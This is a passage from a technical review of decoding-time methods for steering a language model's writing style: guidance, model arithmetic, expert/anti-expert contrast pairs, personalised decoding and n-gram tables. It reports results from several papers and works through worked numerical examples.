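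A "negative prompt", which describes what to move away from, can replace the plain prompt. Sanchez and colleagues took p from the chatbot's default system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and q from an edited version that asked for, for example, "a sad response" instead of an appropriate one. Because the rest of the wording was identical, the difference between p and q came mainly from the edit. In a blind comparison with 611 votes, people judged that the guided reply followed the instruction better 75 percent of the time at λ = 3. The guided replies were about as relevant to the user's question as the ordinary ones until relevance began to decline at λ = 4. The test varied λ from 1 to 6, so each value received only about a hundred votes.

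The ratio q/p, which guidance exaggerates, can also be high for tokens that make no sense. Sanchez and colleagues ranked the vocabulary by this ratio for a prompt about a dragon flying over Paris. "Dragon" often came near the top, but at one step the highest-ranked token was the fragment "ukong".

Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) handle this with a plausibility threshold. The software keeps a token only if

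q(x) ≥ α · maxᵧ q(y)

where the maximum runs over the whole vocabulary, and it gives every other token a probability of zero. In the earlier "quoth" example, q("quoth") is 0.80, so α = 0.1 sets the cutoff at 0.08. The rogue fifth token, with a probability of 0.0001 under q, falls below it. "Said" and "replied" stay available, at 0.10 and 0.099.

Mu and colleagues used this version of guidance to make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct follow its system prompt more reliably. They took p from the same model without the system prompt. The table gives the percentage of test cases passed, first for the original model and then for a version they trained further to obey system prompts.

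| Test | Original, λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 | λ = 2 | Further trained, λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic system prompts | 51.9 | 54.4 | 55.6 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 66.1 |
| Distracting examples | 63.3 | 78.2 | 76.8 | 81.3 | 82.1 | 83.9 |
| Attacks on a password | 55.4 | 59.8 | 61.0 | 77.8 | 78.8 | 79.2 |
| Exact format instructions | 66.6 | 75.5 | 75.1 | 84.0 | 85.1 | 83.4 |

Guidance improved the original model's scores on distracting examples and format instructions by much more than the margin of error. On another test of rule-following, guidance changed the score by less than two points in either direction. The further-trained model gained little on any test, which suggests that guidance mainly helps a model that gives its prompt too little weight. These results are only indirect evidence about style, because the study tested instructions that a response either clearly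 follows or doesn't, and excluded requests such as "respond humorously".

A style prompt may also fail to capture the style. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) compared four ways of prompting Qwen 3 32B to write blog posts, including a control that gave no information about the author, using 50 authors and 1,000 generated texts. On a learned measure of authorship similarity, posts by the same blogger scored 0.756 and posts by different bloggers scored 0.626. All four methods scored below 0.626, so the model's posts resembled the target author less than another person's posts did. Guidance might not fix this, because it amplifies whatever change the prompt makes, including any caricature of the author.

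### Formulas that combine several prompts

Dekoninck and colleagues' model arithmetic extends this approach to any number of prompts, models and classifiers. A user writes a formula such as M_child − 0.6 M_adult, where each M is the model's log-probabilities under one prompt. The software adds the terms and divides by the total weight (1 − 0.6 = 0.4), so the child prompt's probabilities get an exponent of 2.5 and the adult prompt's get −1.5. This is the same as guidance with λ = 2.5 and the adult prompt's distribution as p.

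Dekoninck and colleagues asked a model for a one-sentence fairy tale. With the child prompt alone, it wrote about a princess on a unicorn outwitting a dragon, as in a story written for children. Subtracting the adult prompt produced a unicorn that "pooped ice cream", which sounds more like a story told by a child. Adding a formality classifier produced a baby unicorn with "a beautiful, shimmering mane". The style changed as intended, but the princess and the dragon disappeared.

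A classifier scores a text but does not supply a next-token distribution. The software therefore appends each of the most likely next tokens to the text separately, has the classifier score each result, and uses the scores to adjust the tokens' logits.

The union operator, which takes the larger of two probabilities for each token, helps when the styles have little in common. In one example, the model had to explain what a UFO is, speaking as both a human and an alien. Adding the two sets of log-probabilities gave mostly human speech. With the union, the speaker greeted a "fellow human" and then mentioned "my fellow beings from Earth-2294387523498".

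The union can also limit a subtraction to the tokens that matter. To reduce toxicity, Dekoninck and colleagues used the formula M − 0.96 union(M_toxic, M), where M_toxic is the model under a prompt that asks for toxic text. The total weight is 0.04. If a token is no more likely under the toxic prompt, the union equals M, and the token's score is (1 − 0.96) log M / 0.04 = log M, the same as before. If the toxic prompt makes it more likely, its score becomes

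log M − 24 (log M_toxic − log M)

If a token is twice as likely under the toxic prompt, its probability before rescaling is therefore divided by 2²⁴, or about 17 million. Plain subtraction has no such boundary, and it also raises the probability of tokens just because they are rare in toxic text.

In replies to 2,000 toxic forum messages, Llama-2-13b had an average toxicity score of 0.288. Plain subtraction lowered the score to 0.208, the union formula to 0.201, and the union formula with a toxicity classifier to 0.172. When GPT-4 compared replies from the union formula with those from plain subtraction, it chose the union 40 percent of the time and subtraction 38 percent. For two other models, the split was 41 percent to 33 and 41 percent to 32 in favor of the union.

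In another experiment, closer to style, Dekoninck and colleagues combined prompts for happy, simple and formal answers and varied their weights across 1,000 tasks. They measured each quality with automatic classifiers and found that it rose smoothly with its relative weight, in most cases nearly in a straight line. A user can therefore adjust the strength of such broad qualities predictably. They did not test whether the answers kept their content, or whether the same holds for an individual author's style.

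### A contrast pair

A contrast pair consists of one model trained toward the style, with distribution q⁺, and one trained away from it, with distribution q⁻. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, call them the expert and the anti-expert, and combine them with the base model as follows:

g(x) = p(x) · [q⁺(x) / q⁻(x)]^λ / Z

This adds λ times the difference between the two models' logits to the base model's logits. If both models learned from texts on the same subjects, a word typical of those subjects is likely under both, so the ratio of its two probabilities is close to 1. An ungrammatical word is unlikely under both, so its ratio is also close to 1. The difference between the models therefore mostly reflects style.

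As an invented example, suppose q⁺ comes from old romances and q⁻ from modern retellings of the same stories. The text so far is "The manager left the". The last two columns show the result at λ = 1 with the romance model alone, in the additive form p·q⁺, and with the pair:

| Next token | p | q⁺ | q⁻ | Ratio | Romance model alone | Contrast pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| room | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.091 |
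| office | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.038 | 0.364 |
| chamber | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 | 0.250 | 0.485 |
| castle | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1 | 0.338 | 0.061 |

The romance model alone makes "castle" almost seven times as likely and nearly removes "office", although the sentence is about a manager. With the pair, "office" remains six times as likely as "castle", just as in the base model. "Room" loses probability mainly to "chamber", the older word for the same thing.

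The exponents 1, λ and −λ add up to one, so the formula doesn't implicitly change the temperature. If q⁺ and q⁻ are identical, the formula leaves the base distribution unchanged. If the base model serves as q⁻, the formula becomes p^(1−λ) (q⁺)^λ, which is ordinary geometric mixing. Classifier-free guidance is thus a contrast pair in which the plainly prompted model is both the base and the anti-expert.

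The cancellation depends on matched corpora. If the romance model's counterpart were trained on news reports, words like "castle" would remain after the subtraction along with the old-fashioned words. To reduce toxicity, Liu and colleagues trained both models on comments from the same dataset, about 160,000 toxic and 1.4 million non-toxic. The chance that GPT-2 Large, their base model, would produce at least one toxic text in 25 attempts fell from 52 to 13 percent. When the base model replaced the trained expert, the figure was 19 percent and perplexity was 52, up from 32 with both trained models.

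Their sentiment experiment shows that a specialised model can impose its subject as well as its style. The expert, trained on about 5,000 positive film reviews, tended to turn every text toward films when used alone. It continued neutral prompts positively 80 percent of the time, with a perplexity of 64. Combining the contrast pair with the base model raised the positive share to 94 percent and lowered perplexity to 46. The unsteered base model scored 50 percent, with a perplexity of 29. Because the combined method adds both the base model and the subtraction, comparing it with the expert alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

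A contrast pair needs little data when the models are already pretrained. A pair trained on about 650 toxic comments, for three minutes on one graphics processor, reduced toxicity to about the level of the strongest competing method. More data improved the result. A pair can also steer a model it was not built from. Liu and colleagues used GPT-2 models to steer GPT-3, although the GPT-3 service returned only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. GPT-3's rate of toxic output fell from 52 to 11 percent. Later work on proxy-tuning uses the same formula with larger models.

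The rule for excluding unlikely tokens matters a great deal for unusual styles, because a cutoff based on the base model's probabilities protects fluency but also blocks rare words that may define the style. Liu and colleagues keep only the base model's most likely tokens, up to a total probability of 0.9, and then apply the ratio. In the "quoth" example, "said", "replied" and "asked" already add up to 0.95, so the software discards "quoth" before applying the ratio, whatever the value of λ. Mu and colleagues apply their threshold to q instead, which would keep "quoth".

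Liu and colleagues also tried rewriting existing sentences, replacing the base model with one that takes the original sentence as input. Steering toward negative sentiment turned "Oatmilk is tasty and good for the environment" into "Oatmilk is toxic and bad for the environment." The two style models received only the output so far, not the original sentence. Sentiment is also part of a sentence's meaning, so this result is little evidence of how the method would handle a style that can change without altering the facts. Liu and colleagues conclude that rewriting needs further work.

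### Systems for individual users

Recent systems apply these ideas to the writing of one person. Bu, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference*, train a small add-on to a model on a user's past texts and then contrast the adapted model q with the generic model p. Their method, CoPe, always chooses the token with the highest value of

log q(x) − α log p(x)

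among those that pass a plausibility threshold on q. Here α is the strength of the contrast. For α below 1, this gives the same choices as guidance at λ = 1/(1−α), since multiplying all the scores by a positive number doesn't change their order. An α of 0.5 thus corresponds to λ = 2.

Across five writing tasks with 100 users, CoPe's ROUGE-L score was on average 5.7 percent higher than that of a user-adapted model without the contrast. ROUGE-L compares word sequences in the output with those in the user's real text. CoPe also had an extra round of training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing.

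*CARD* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the better-documented system. It groups users with similar writing, trains one add-on for each group, and then learns 128 numbers for each user. At every step, a small shared network turns the model's internal state and these numbers into a correction Δ(x), and the software adds β Δ(x) to the logits of the most likely tokens. This has the same effect on those tokens as the additive form p·q^β, with q proportional to exp(Δ), but q comes from the small network instead of a complete second language model.

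The system learns the correction by comparing each text the user wrote with the group model's answer to the same prompt. Because the prompt is the same, the differences between the two texts should reflect the user's style more than the subject. Matched corpora serve the same purpose in a contrast pair.

Song and colleagues tested CARD with Qwen3-8B on six tasks, each scored with two versions of ROUGE, and CARD came first in 10 of the 12 comparisons. For news headlines, ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, rose from 0.146 without personalisation to 0.218, while the best competing method reached 0.178. Without the user's 128 numbers, CARD scored 0.148. Five past texts per user were enough to reach about 0.216. Gains were smaller on the other tasks, where scores rose, for example, from 0.497 to 0.521 for paraphrased tweets and from 0.247 to 0.252 for posts on a given topic.

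ROUGE counts any shared words, including names and subjects, so it is a weak measure of style. The human ratings don't measure closeness to the real author, because people rated CARD's titles for scholarly papers 10.5 percent higher than the titles the users had written. Neither paper's main results include an authorship measure like the one on which the prompted Qwen model did poorly.

### When the tokenizers differ

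All these formulas combine two probabilities for the same token. If the models use different tokenizers, token number 500 may be "said" in one and "ing" in the other, so adding their logits by token number combines scores for unrelated text. Matching tokens by spelling solves only part of the problem. Suppose the base model has a single token for "unhappy" with a probability of 0.20, while the style model has no such token and splits the word into "un" and "happy". Geometric mixing would then rule the word out, even though the style model may give "un" a probability of 0.30 and "happy" after it 0.50, or 0.15 for the whole word.

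The simplest solution is to avoid the mismatch. A developer who trains a small style model from scratch can use the base model's tokenizer, and one who fine-tunes an existing model can choose a smaller member of the same family. A style prompt avoids the problem because one model supplies both distributions. With a contrast pair, the base model and both models in the pair must be compatible.

If the style model cannot be replaced, the software can compare complete words or sentences instead of tokens. The base model proposes several candidates, and each model scores them with its own tokenizer by multiplying the probabilities of their tokens. When the candidates are words, each score must also include the probability that the word ends there. Otherwise, the score for "happy" would also count longer words such as "happyish". The software then combines the two models' scores and picks a candidate.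 This method works with any pair of models, but it can only choose among the base model's proposals, so rare stylistic words may never appear.

A more exact method converts both models to a shared set of smaller tokens, such as single bytes, and mixes them there. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* provides a conversion that preserves the probabilities each model assigns to text. Generating the same sentence from smaller tokens takes more steps, and therefore more computation.

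### Running cost

The table compares the base model's measured generation times with and without a neural style distribution mixed in. Liu and colleagues timed continuations of up to 20 tokens, and Dekoninck and colleagues timed single tokens.

| Setup | Base alone | With mixing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large with two small models | 0.094 s | 0.186 s | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 Large with two medium models | 0.094 s | 0.240 s | 2.6 |
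| GPT-2 Large with two large models | 0.094 s | 0.334 s | 3.6 |
| Llama-2-13b with one style prompt | 24.9 ms | 48.4 ms | 1.9 |
| The same, with speculative sampling | 24.9 ms | 30.4 ms | 1.2 |
| Llama-2-13b with three style prompts | 24.9 ms | 97.0 ms | 3.9 |
| The same, with speculative sampling | 24.9 ms | 46.1 ms | 1.9 |

Small style models save less time than their size suggests. Two copies of GPT-2 Small add about a third to the number of parameters but double the time. A style prompt needs no extra model in memory, but it nearly doubles the computation, which a developer could instead spend on a larger model. Sanchez and colleagues compared a guided model with an unguided one twice its size on nine general benchmarks. They found no significant difference on five, while the guided model did better on two and the larger model did better on the other two.

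Speculative sampling recovers much of the lost time. In its usual form, a small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them all in a single run, which is much faster than generating them one by one. Dekoninck and colleagues let the base model write the draft and run the style prompt only for the check. If a token fails the check against the full mixture, the software draws a replacement and discards the rest of the draft. The acceptance rule gives the final text exactly the same distribution as mixing at every step. The saving shrinks as λ grows, because more of the base model's tokens fail the check when the style is stronger.

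## What happens when the style distribution is an n-gram table?

An n-gram table is the easiest style distribution to build, because it takes only counting. The corpus can be tiny, as with one table described below, which comes from 11,350 tokens of a single character's dialogue. *The COUNT* (Magnusson, Smith and Koh, 2026) points out that people can also read a table's rows and correct them by hand. The weakness of a table is that it predicts from only the last few tokens.

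Two experiments have used n-gram tables to steer a frozen language model toward a style. In *Transferring Extreme Subword Style Using Ngram Model-Based Logit Scaling*, Messner and Lippincott (2025) largely succeeded in imitating dialect spelling, while Ahmed largely failed to imitate a novel, news headlines and scientific abstracts. Both used similarly short contexts, so short context alone cannot explain the different results.

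### How a table predicts the next token

An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens. A table of order n predicts a token from the n−1 tokens before it, called the context. The token's probability is the number of times it followed that context divided by the number of times the context occurred. *NGPU-LM* (Bataev, Andrusenko and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the structure with a table built from the text "the cat sat on the mat". The context "on the" occurs once, and "mat" follows it, so a table of order 3 gives "mat" a probability of 1 after "on the" and every other word a probability of 0.

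Backoff fills in those zeros by shortening the context. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, introduced a simple version known as stupid backoff:

score(w | context) = count(context, w) / count(context), if w ever followed the context

score(w | context) = 0.4 × score(w | context without its first token), otherwise

For "cat" after "on the", the software drops "on" and looks up "the". That word occurs twice, once before "cat", so the score is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. "Sat" never follows "the", so its score is its overall frequency of 1/6 multiplied by 0.4 twice, or 0.027. The scores of the five different words add up to 1.31, so they are not true probabilities. In the additive form, the excess shifts every logit by the same amount, so it is harmless, but only if every token receives a score.

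In other versions, the probabilities sum to 1. Bataev and colleagues store a separate penalty for each context in their tables instead of using a fixed 0.4. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) shortens the context only when the whole context is missing from the corpus. Tokens that never follow a context found in the corpus therefore still get zero probability.

### Imitating dialect spelling

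Nineteenth-century American dialect fiction often respells words to suggest pronunciation, so that "when" becomes "w'en" and "was" becomes "wuz". Messner and Lippincott chose five targets from this literature, including the dialogue of Julius, the storyteller in Charles Chesnutt's *Conjure* tales. For each target they built tables of orders 1 to 4, using the language model's own tokenizer. At every step, the software adds a bonus to the logits of the tokens that the table predicts:

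bonus(x) = −f / log q(x)

Here q(x) is the table's probability for the token and f sets the strength of the bonus. The logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative, so the bonus is always positive. The software uses the order-4 table if it has a prediction; otherwise it falls back to orders 3, 2 and 1. Each order has its own f, and a value of 0 switches that order off. If no table has a prediction, the logits are unchanged.

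With f = 1 and natural logarithms, the bonus has this shape:

| Table's probability, q | Bonus | Factor by which the token's odds grow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.22 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.44 | 4.2 |
| 0.9 | 9.49 | about 13,000 |

The bonus stays small until the table gives one token a probability close to 1, and then it outweighs the base model's probabilities. This suits spelling, because the tokenizer splits "w'en" into several pieces, and after the first pieces, a table of Julius's speech gives the next one a very high probability. When the next token depends on what happens next in the story, the table usually spreads its probability over many tokens, so the bonus is small and the choice depends mostly on the base model.

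The same shape creates a risk of copying. A context that occurs only once in the corpus has a single continuation. Plain counting gives that continuation q = 1, which makes the formula divide by zero. The paper does not explain how the software handles this case, which must arise often in a corpus of 11,350 tokens. Even at q = 0.9, the text is likely to follow the corpus word for word until it reaches a context with more than one continuation.

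Messner and Lippincott generated stories of up to 256 tokens from 50 prompts, mainly with Mistral-Instruct-7B, and scored them with GPT-2 Large. They were not looking for low perplexity. Dialect spelling surprises GPT-2, so a good imitation of Julius should surprise it about as much as his real dialogue does. The results for Julius were:

| Text | Sampled | Greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Julius's real dialogue | 166.5 | 166.5 |
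| Steered, orders 1 to 4 | 159.7 | 76.3 |
| Steered, orders 1 to 3 | 124.5 | 76.3 |
| Steered, orders 2 to 4 | 140.3 | 82.4 |
| Steered, orders 2 and 3 | 154.4 | 82.4 |
| Prompted to imitate Julius, three prompts | 19.7 to 22.2 | not tested |
| Neither steered nor prompted for dialect | 17.1 | 14.1 |

For comparison, ordinary stories written by people scored 41.0. So steering moved the sampled text's score most of the way to the target, while prompting barely changed it.

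The greedy column also shows how noisy the sampled scores are. Adding the order-4 table left the greedy score unchanged to two decimal places for Julius and the other four targets, so the table apparently had no effect. The sampled scores with and without it still differ by 35 points, which must be due to chance in the sampling. The scores are therefore too noisy to show which of the four settings is best, but they do show a difference between steering and prompting, because that difference is about three times as large.

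Greedy choice never reached the target because it picks a dialect spelling only when that spelling is more probable than every alternative. Suppose the base model gives such a spelling a probability of 0.05 and the table gives it 0.5. The bonus raises its probability to 0.18. Greedy choice would still never pick it, but sampling would pick it nearly one time in five, and each dialect word then becomes part of the context for the next prediction. Sampling alone explains little of the difference, because it raised the perplexity of unsteered text by only three points.

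### What the dialect samples look like

One prompt asked for a story in which Leonardo DiCaprio deliberately ruins his career. The Julius version begins "In de mawnin' glow of a smoldering Hollywood career". It contains "pussew" for "pursue" and "repu'ceation" for "reputation", spellings that do not appear in Julius's dialogue, so the tables had supplied patterns that the base model could extend to new words. The actor's name is spelled correctly, and pronouns and conjunctions are mostly placed grammatically.

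The sense of the story suffered more. DiCaprio "stood before a full er cow-peas", where "full er" is dialect for "full of" and the container is missing. The phrase "a man in dis settlement w'en he wuz" appears twice within a few lines, although the story has no settlement. Both look like fragments of Julius's tales that the tables completed regardless of the plot. Stories steered toward Mr. Dooley, Peter Finley Dunne's Irish-American character, have the same fault. In two versions of a story about an actor's revenge on a novelist, the phrase "every tramp who comes" appears for no reason.

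These fragments make the scores harder to interpret, because nonsense and dialect both raise GPT-2's perplexity. A perplexity of 150 could reflect good dialect, broken sentences or some of each, and nobody rated the stories for either. As a check, Messner and Lippincott scored the real dialogue with GPT-2 plus the bonus, reasoning that helpful tables should make it more predictable. The check is weak because the tables came from the same dialogue. The published columns also seem to be out of order. With the bonus switched off, the score for Julius should be 166.5, but the paper lists 49.9 for him and 166.6 for another character, Remus. Either way, the bonus lowers the score considerably, to about 27 or 37.

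The comparison with prompting is also limited because the prompts named a storyteller's era, the author or the character but included no passage to imitate. One prompt did get some dialect from Mistral for Remus, such as "chilren" and "dis here's a mighty strange tale", before the text drifted back to standard spelling. A newer model, or a prompt containing a page of Julius's dialogue, might do much better. Steering also depended on the base model, and the sampled Julius stories scored only 23 to 55 when that model was Llama 3.2 3B.

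### Imitating a novel, headlines and abstracts

Ahmed used n-gram tables of orders 1 to 3 to steer TinyLlama-1.1B toward the style of three corpora: an English text of *Don Quixote*, news headlines from CNN and the Daily Mail, and abstracts of scientific papers. At each step, the software looked up the current context in the tables of all three orders, took a weighted sum of the log-probabilities and added λ times that sum to the base model's logits. Ahmed tried 14 values of λ from 0 to 1 on 20 prompts and scored the results by style perplexity and base-model perplexity.

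Only *Don Quixote* at λ = 0.1 improved on the unsteered model (λ = 0). Style perplexity fell by 24.7 percent, and base-model perplexity fell from 43.4 to 21.1. Higher values of λ led to extreme perplexities, incoherent text and lower measured word overlap. For headlines and abstracts, no positive λ improved style or fluency. The pattern was the same for sampling and greedy decoding.

Prompting the model for the style of Cervantes, one of two baselines, beat the tables. The other baseline, LoRA, was substantially stronger overall. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. It requires a training run, which the tables were meant to avoid, but a prompt takes even less work to prepare than a table.

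Ahmed's samples show what lies behind the averages. Each text continues the sentence "I still remember the moment when everything began to change."

| Setting | Style perplexity | Base-model perplexity | Continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 784.1 | 1.9 | A friend visits and comforts the narrator |
| λ = 0.2 | 646.0 | 2.1 | The narrator finds a pink rose, a symbol of hope |
| λ = 0.4 | 392.6 | 1.4 | A loop about rain, salt, sun and waves |
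| λ = 0.6 | 2,632.4 | 1.7 | A film script that repeats "You're welcome" |
| λ = 0.8 | 5,077.8 | 2.1 | A film script with a circular telephone call |
| λ = 1 | 6,826.5 | 2.9 | A film script in which a mother chokes |
| Prompt only | 172.4 | 2.1 | A bearded knight with a sword appears |

The text at λ = 0.4 repeatedly uses the phrase "the feeling of the rain on my skin". It is plainly worse than the unsteered story but scores better on both perplexities. Repetition is easy for TinyLlama to predict, and the repeated words are largely ones like "the", "of" and "my", which are common in any English book. Nothing in the text resembles Cervantes. Even the prompted text, which has the best style perplexity of the seven, resembles Cervantes at least as much because it features a knight as because of its phrasing.

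This makes the one success at λ = 0.1 hard to interpret. The average base-model perplexity of 43.4 is also far above the unsteered sample's 1.9. If the average is a simple mean over the 20 prompts, a few very high scores may dominate it. For example, nineteen texts at 2 and one at 830 would average 43.4, and improving only that one text could halve the average.

Ahmed attributes the collapse to a mismatch between the two models, since the table uses only the last two tokens while the language model uses the whole text. At low λ the language model's probabilities can outweigh the table's. At high λ the table's probabilities dominate, favoring words that fit the last two tokens but not the wider text, and the output falls into a loop to which the table assigns high probability. On this account, results were best for *Don Quixote* because one author's habits, such as "thou art", form stable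 short patterns, whereas headlines and abstracts mix many writers and depend on longer structures.

### A problem in the printed formula

Another explanation, inferred from the formula printed in Ahmed's paper, is that steering moves probability away from words in the style corpus and toward words the corpus lacks. The formula adds log-probabilities only for tokens listed in the tables. Since a log-probability is never positive, this lowers a listed token's logit, or leaves it unchanged if the probability is exactly 1. An unlisted token keeps its full logit. The software may have worked differently from the printed formula.

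Suppose a token has probabilities of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 in the tables of orders 1, 2 and 3, which carry weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. At λ = 1 its logit changes by

0.1 × log 0.01 + 0.3 × log 0.1 + 0.6 × log 0.5 = −0.46 − 0.69 − 0.42 = −1.57

The token's odds against an unlisted token fall to 21 percent of their previous value (e^−1.57 = 0.21), even though the first token follows this context half the time in the style corpus. If it occurred in the corpus but never in this context, only the order-1 term would apply, and the odds would fall to 63 percent. The penalty is therefore heavier for a phrase the author used. At λ = 0.1, the token in the first case keeps 85 percent of its odds, which could explain why only the weakest steering was safe.

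The earlier example, the word after '"Stay," he', shows how much the result depends on the unlisted tokens. Suppose a single n-gram table lists "quoth" at 0.80, "said" at 0.10 and "replied" at 0.099, but not "asked". The fifth column gives "asked" a floor of 0.001 instead of leaving it out. The last column uses Messner and Lippincott's bonus with f = 1.

| Next token | Base model | Log q for listed tokens only, λ = 0.1 | Log q for listed tokens only, λ = 1 | Log q for every token, λ = 1 | Bonus of −1/log q |
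|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| said | 0.60 | 0.578 | 0.267 | 0.481 | 0.159 |
| replied | 0.25 | 0.241 | 0.110 | 0.198 | 0.066 |
| quoth | 0.05 | 0.059 | 0.178 | 0.320 | 0.758 |
| asked | 0.10 | 0.121 | 0.445 | 0.001 | 0.017 |

When the rule skips unlisted tokens, "asked" becomes the most likely word at λ = 1 because the romances never use it here. "Quoth" also becomes more likely, since the rule lowers its score less than those of "said" and "replied". Among listed words, the rule still favours the style, so a little steering can help before unlisted words become the most likely.

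Speech recognition researchers have described the same flaw. A transducer, a common type of speech recogniser, outputs either a token or a "blank" that moves it to the next slice of audio. An n-gram model has no probability for the blank, so the usual method adds λ log q to the token scores and leaves the blank's score unchanged. *Pushing the Limits of Beam Search Decoding for Transducer-based ASR models* (Grigoryan, Bataev and colleagues, 2025) reports that a larger λ then "disproportionately lowers" the token scores, and the recogniser drops words from the transcript.

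They fix this by giving the blank a score too, equal to λ times the logarithm of the recogniser's probability for it. On recordings of financial speech, the word error rate was 12.81 percent with an older system and 11.43 percent with theirs, although the new system also changed how it searched for the best transcript. Bataev and colleagues had avoided the problem differently. In their system, the recogniser first picks either the blank or a token. If it picks a token, the system adds n-gram scores for the entire vocabulary and picks again. The word error rate on spoken commands fell from 22.47 to 20.36 percent.

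For text, this can be repaired by giving unlisted tokens a small positive probability. Magnusson and colleagues do this in a comparison that multiplies a frozen model's distribution by an n-gram distribution raised to the power 0.1. Their table lists eight continuations at each step, and the other 100,270 or so tokens share a total probability of at least 0.0001. At that minimum, an unlisted token's score falls to about an eighth of its original value, while a listed token with an n-gram probability of 0.5 keeps 93 percent of its score. They found that swapping in a table from mathematics, law or biomedicine can adapt a frozen model to that field without training.

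That result shows that a repaired rule can work, though under much easier conditions than Ahmed's. The smallest of the three field-specific tables came from more than 10 billion tokens, and the test measured how well the model predicted reference answers, without judging any text it wrote. The paper's main method, which feeds the table's predictions into the network as an extra input during training, improved general performance more than mixing at the output did.

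### How far does the negative result reach?

The two explanations imply different results at high λ. If the table were overpowering the language model, the output should follow the table's preferences and have low style perplexity and high base-model perplexity. Ahmed's samples showed the opposite. At λ = 1, style perplexity was nearly nine times that of the unsteered text, while base-model perplexity was only 2.9. The loop at λ = 0.6 also had a style perplexity of 2,632, so it was hardly the table's most probable continuation.

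The content of those texts fits the printed formula better. Scene headings such as "INT. KITCHEN - DAY" and characters named Jenna and Jane do not belong in *Don Quixote*, and a rule that does not penalize unlisted tokens would push the model toward such material. The poor results for headlines and abstracts fit both explanations. Varied corpora offer more continuations for each context, so each continuation has a lower probability, and the printed formula penalizes less probable continuations more.

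Messner and Lippincott's results support the same conclusion. Their tables used about as little context, since the order-4 table apparently had no effect, but listed tokens gained probability, and the text moved strongly toward the target style. The comparison is imperfect because they used a larger base model and a style that lies mostly within single words. Three or four tokens are enough to respell "when" but not to capture the structure of one of Cervantes's long sentences.

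Short context is still a limitation, and evidence for this comes from work without this flaw. Liu, Min and colleagues built tables from hundreds of billions of tokens, far more than any style corpus contains, but a table of order 5 predicted the next token of human-written text correctly only 29 percent of the time. With no limit on context length, accuracy rose to 47 percent. Arithmetic mixing with these unlimited tables lowered the perplexity of Llama-2 70B on test text from 4.65 to 3.95. In preliminary experiments with open-ended generation, however, the tables sometimes supplied totally irrelevant tokens, and the text went off topic.

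More context may not fix this. *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) tested a distribution built from stored passages that the network represented similarly to the current one, so it used much more context than the last few tokens. Arithmetic mixing at λ = 0.25 reduced perplexity from 14.8 to 12.6, but three professional editors and teachers preferred the plain model's continuations 51 percent of the time. Mixing improved the prediction of only 42 percent of tokens and slightly worsened most of the rest. Predictions from the stored passages also became less certain as the generated text grew longer. Both studies aimed to improve text in general, not to produce a particular style, so they are more informative about the harm from mixing in a corpus than about the possible gain in style.

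Training the two models together may avoid some of these errors. In *N-gram Is Back*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2022) trained a neural model to learn only what an n-gram model had not captured. The pair outperformed ordinary neural models in language modelling, translation and summarisation, and could be adapted to a new domain by replacing the n-gram model, without further training. Style mixing, however, adds an n-gram table to a model that was trained without one.

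If the printed formula caused the collapse, Ahmed's figures are weak evidence about n-gram tables in general, and prompting and LoRA outperformed only one faulty rule. If short context caused it, the result should extend to any small table used for sentence structure or rhetoric, but much less to spelling. The evidence suggests that the formula caused the runaway style perplexity, though short context would probably produce stray phrases even with a correct rule. Repeating the experiment with a minimum probability for tokens missing from the table would separate the two effects. Style perplexity should then fall as λ rises, and any remaining incoherence would come from the table.

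## Why does mixing token by token differ from mixing whole texts?

The methods described so far combine p and q at every token and rescale each time, which gives a token-level mixture. A text-level mixture applies the same formulas to the probabilities of whole texts under each model and rescales once, over all possible texts. With the same models and the same λ, the two mixtures usually favour different texts, because a token that is likely under both models can lead to a point where few next tokens are likely under both.

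### The factor that token-level mixing drops

A model's probability for a text y is the product of its probabilities for each token in turn, including the token that ends the text. Text-level geometric mixing is therefore

G(y) = p(y)^(1−λ) q(y)^λ / (the sum of this score over all texts)

Token-level mixing has the same numerator but divides by a separate normaliser at each step. If Zₜ is the sum of p^(1−λ) q^λ over all candidates for token t, given the tokens before it, then

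g(y) = p(y)^(1−λ) q(y)^λ / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T)

Comparing the two formulas gives

G(y) ∝ g(y) · Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T

*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies the same algebra to a single model at a low temperature, and points out that the token-by-token and whole-text distributions match only if the product of the normalisers is the same for every text.

For λ between 0 and 1, Z cannot exceed 1, because a weighted geometric mean is never larger than the weighted average, and the weighted averages of p and q add up to 1. Z equals 1 when p and q are identical and shrinks as they diverge. It was 0.61 for the word after '"Stay," he' and only 0.16 in the earlier example where p and q had different most likely words. Text-level mixing multiplies the weight of every text that passes through such a point by that 0.16. Token-level mixing rescales the probabilities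 at each step to add up to 1, so a disagreement later in the text doesn't make the text less likely to reach that point.

A two-word example shows the effect at λ = 0.5. Both models start with "a" or "Carl", each with probability 0.5. After "a", p gives the words X and Y probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while q gives them 0.1 and 0.9. After "Carl", both models always continue with "Sagan".

| Text | p | q | Token-level mixture | Text-level mixture |
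|---|---|---|---|---|
| a X | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| a Y | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| Carl Sagan | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.625 |

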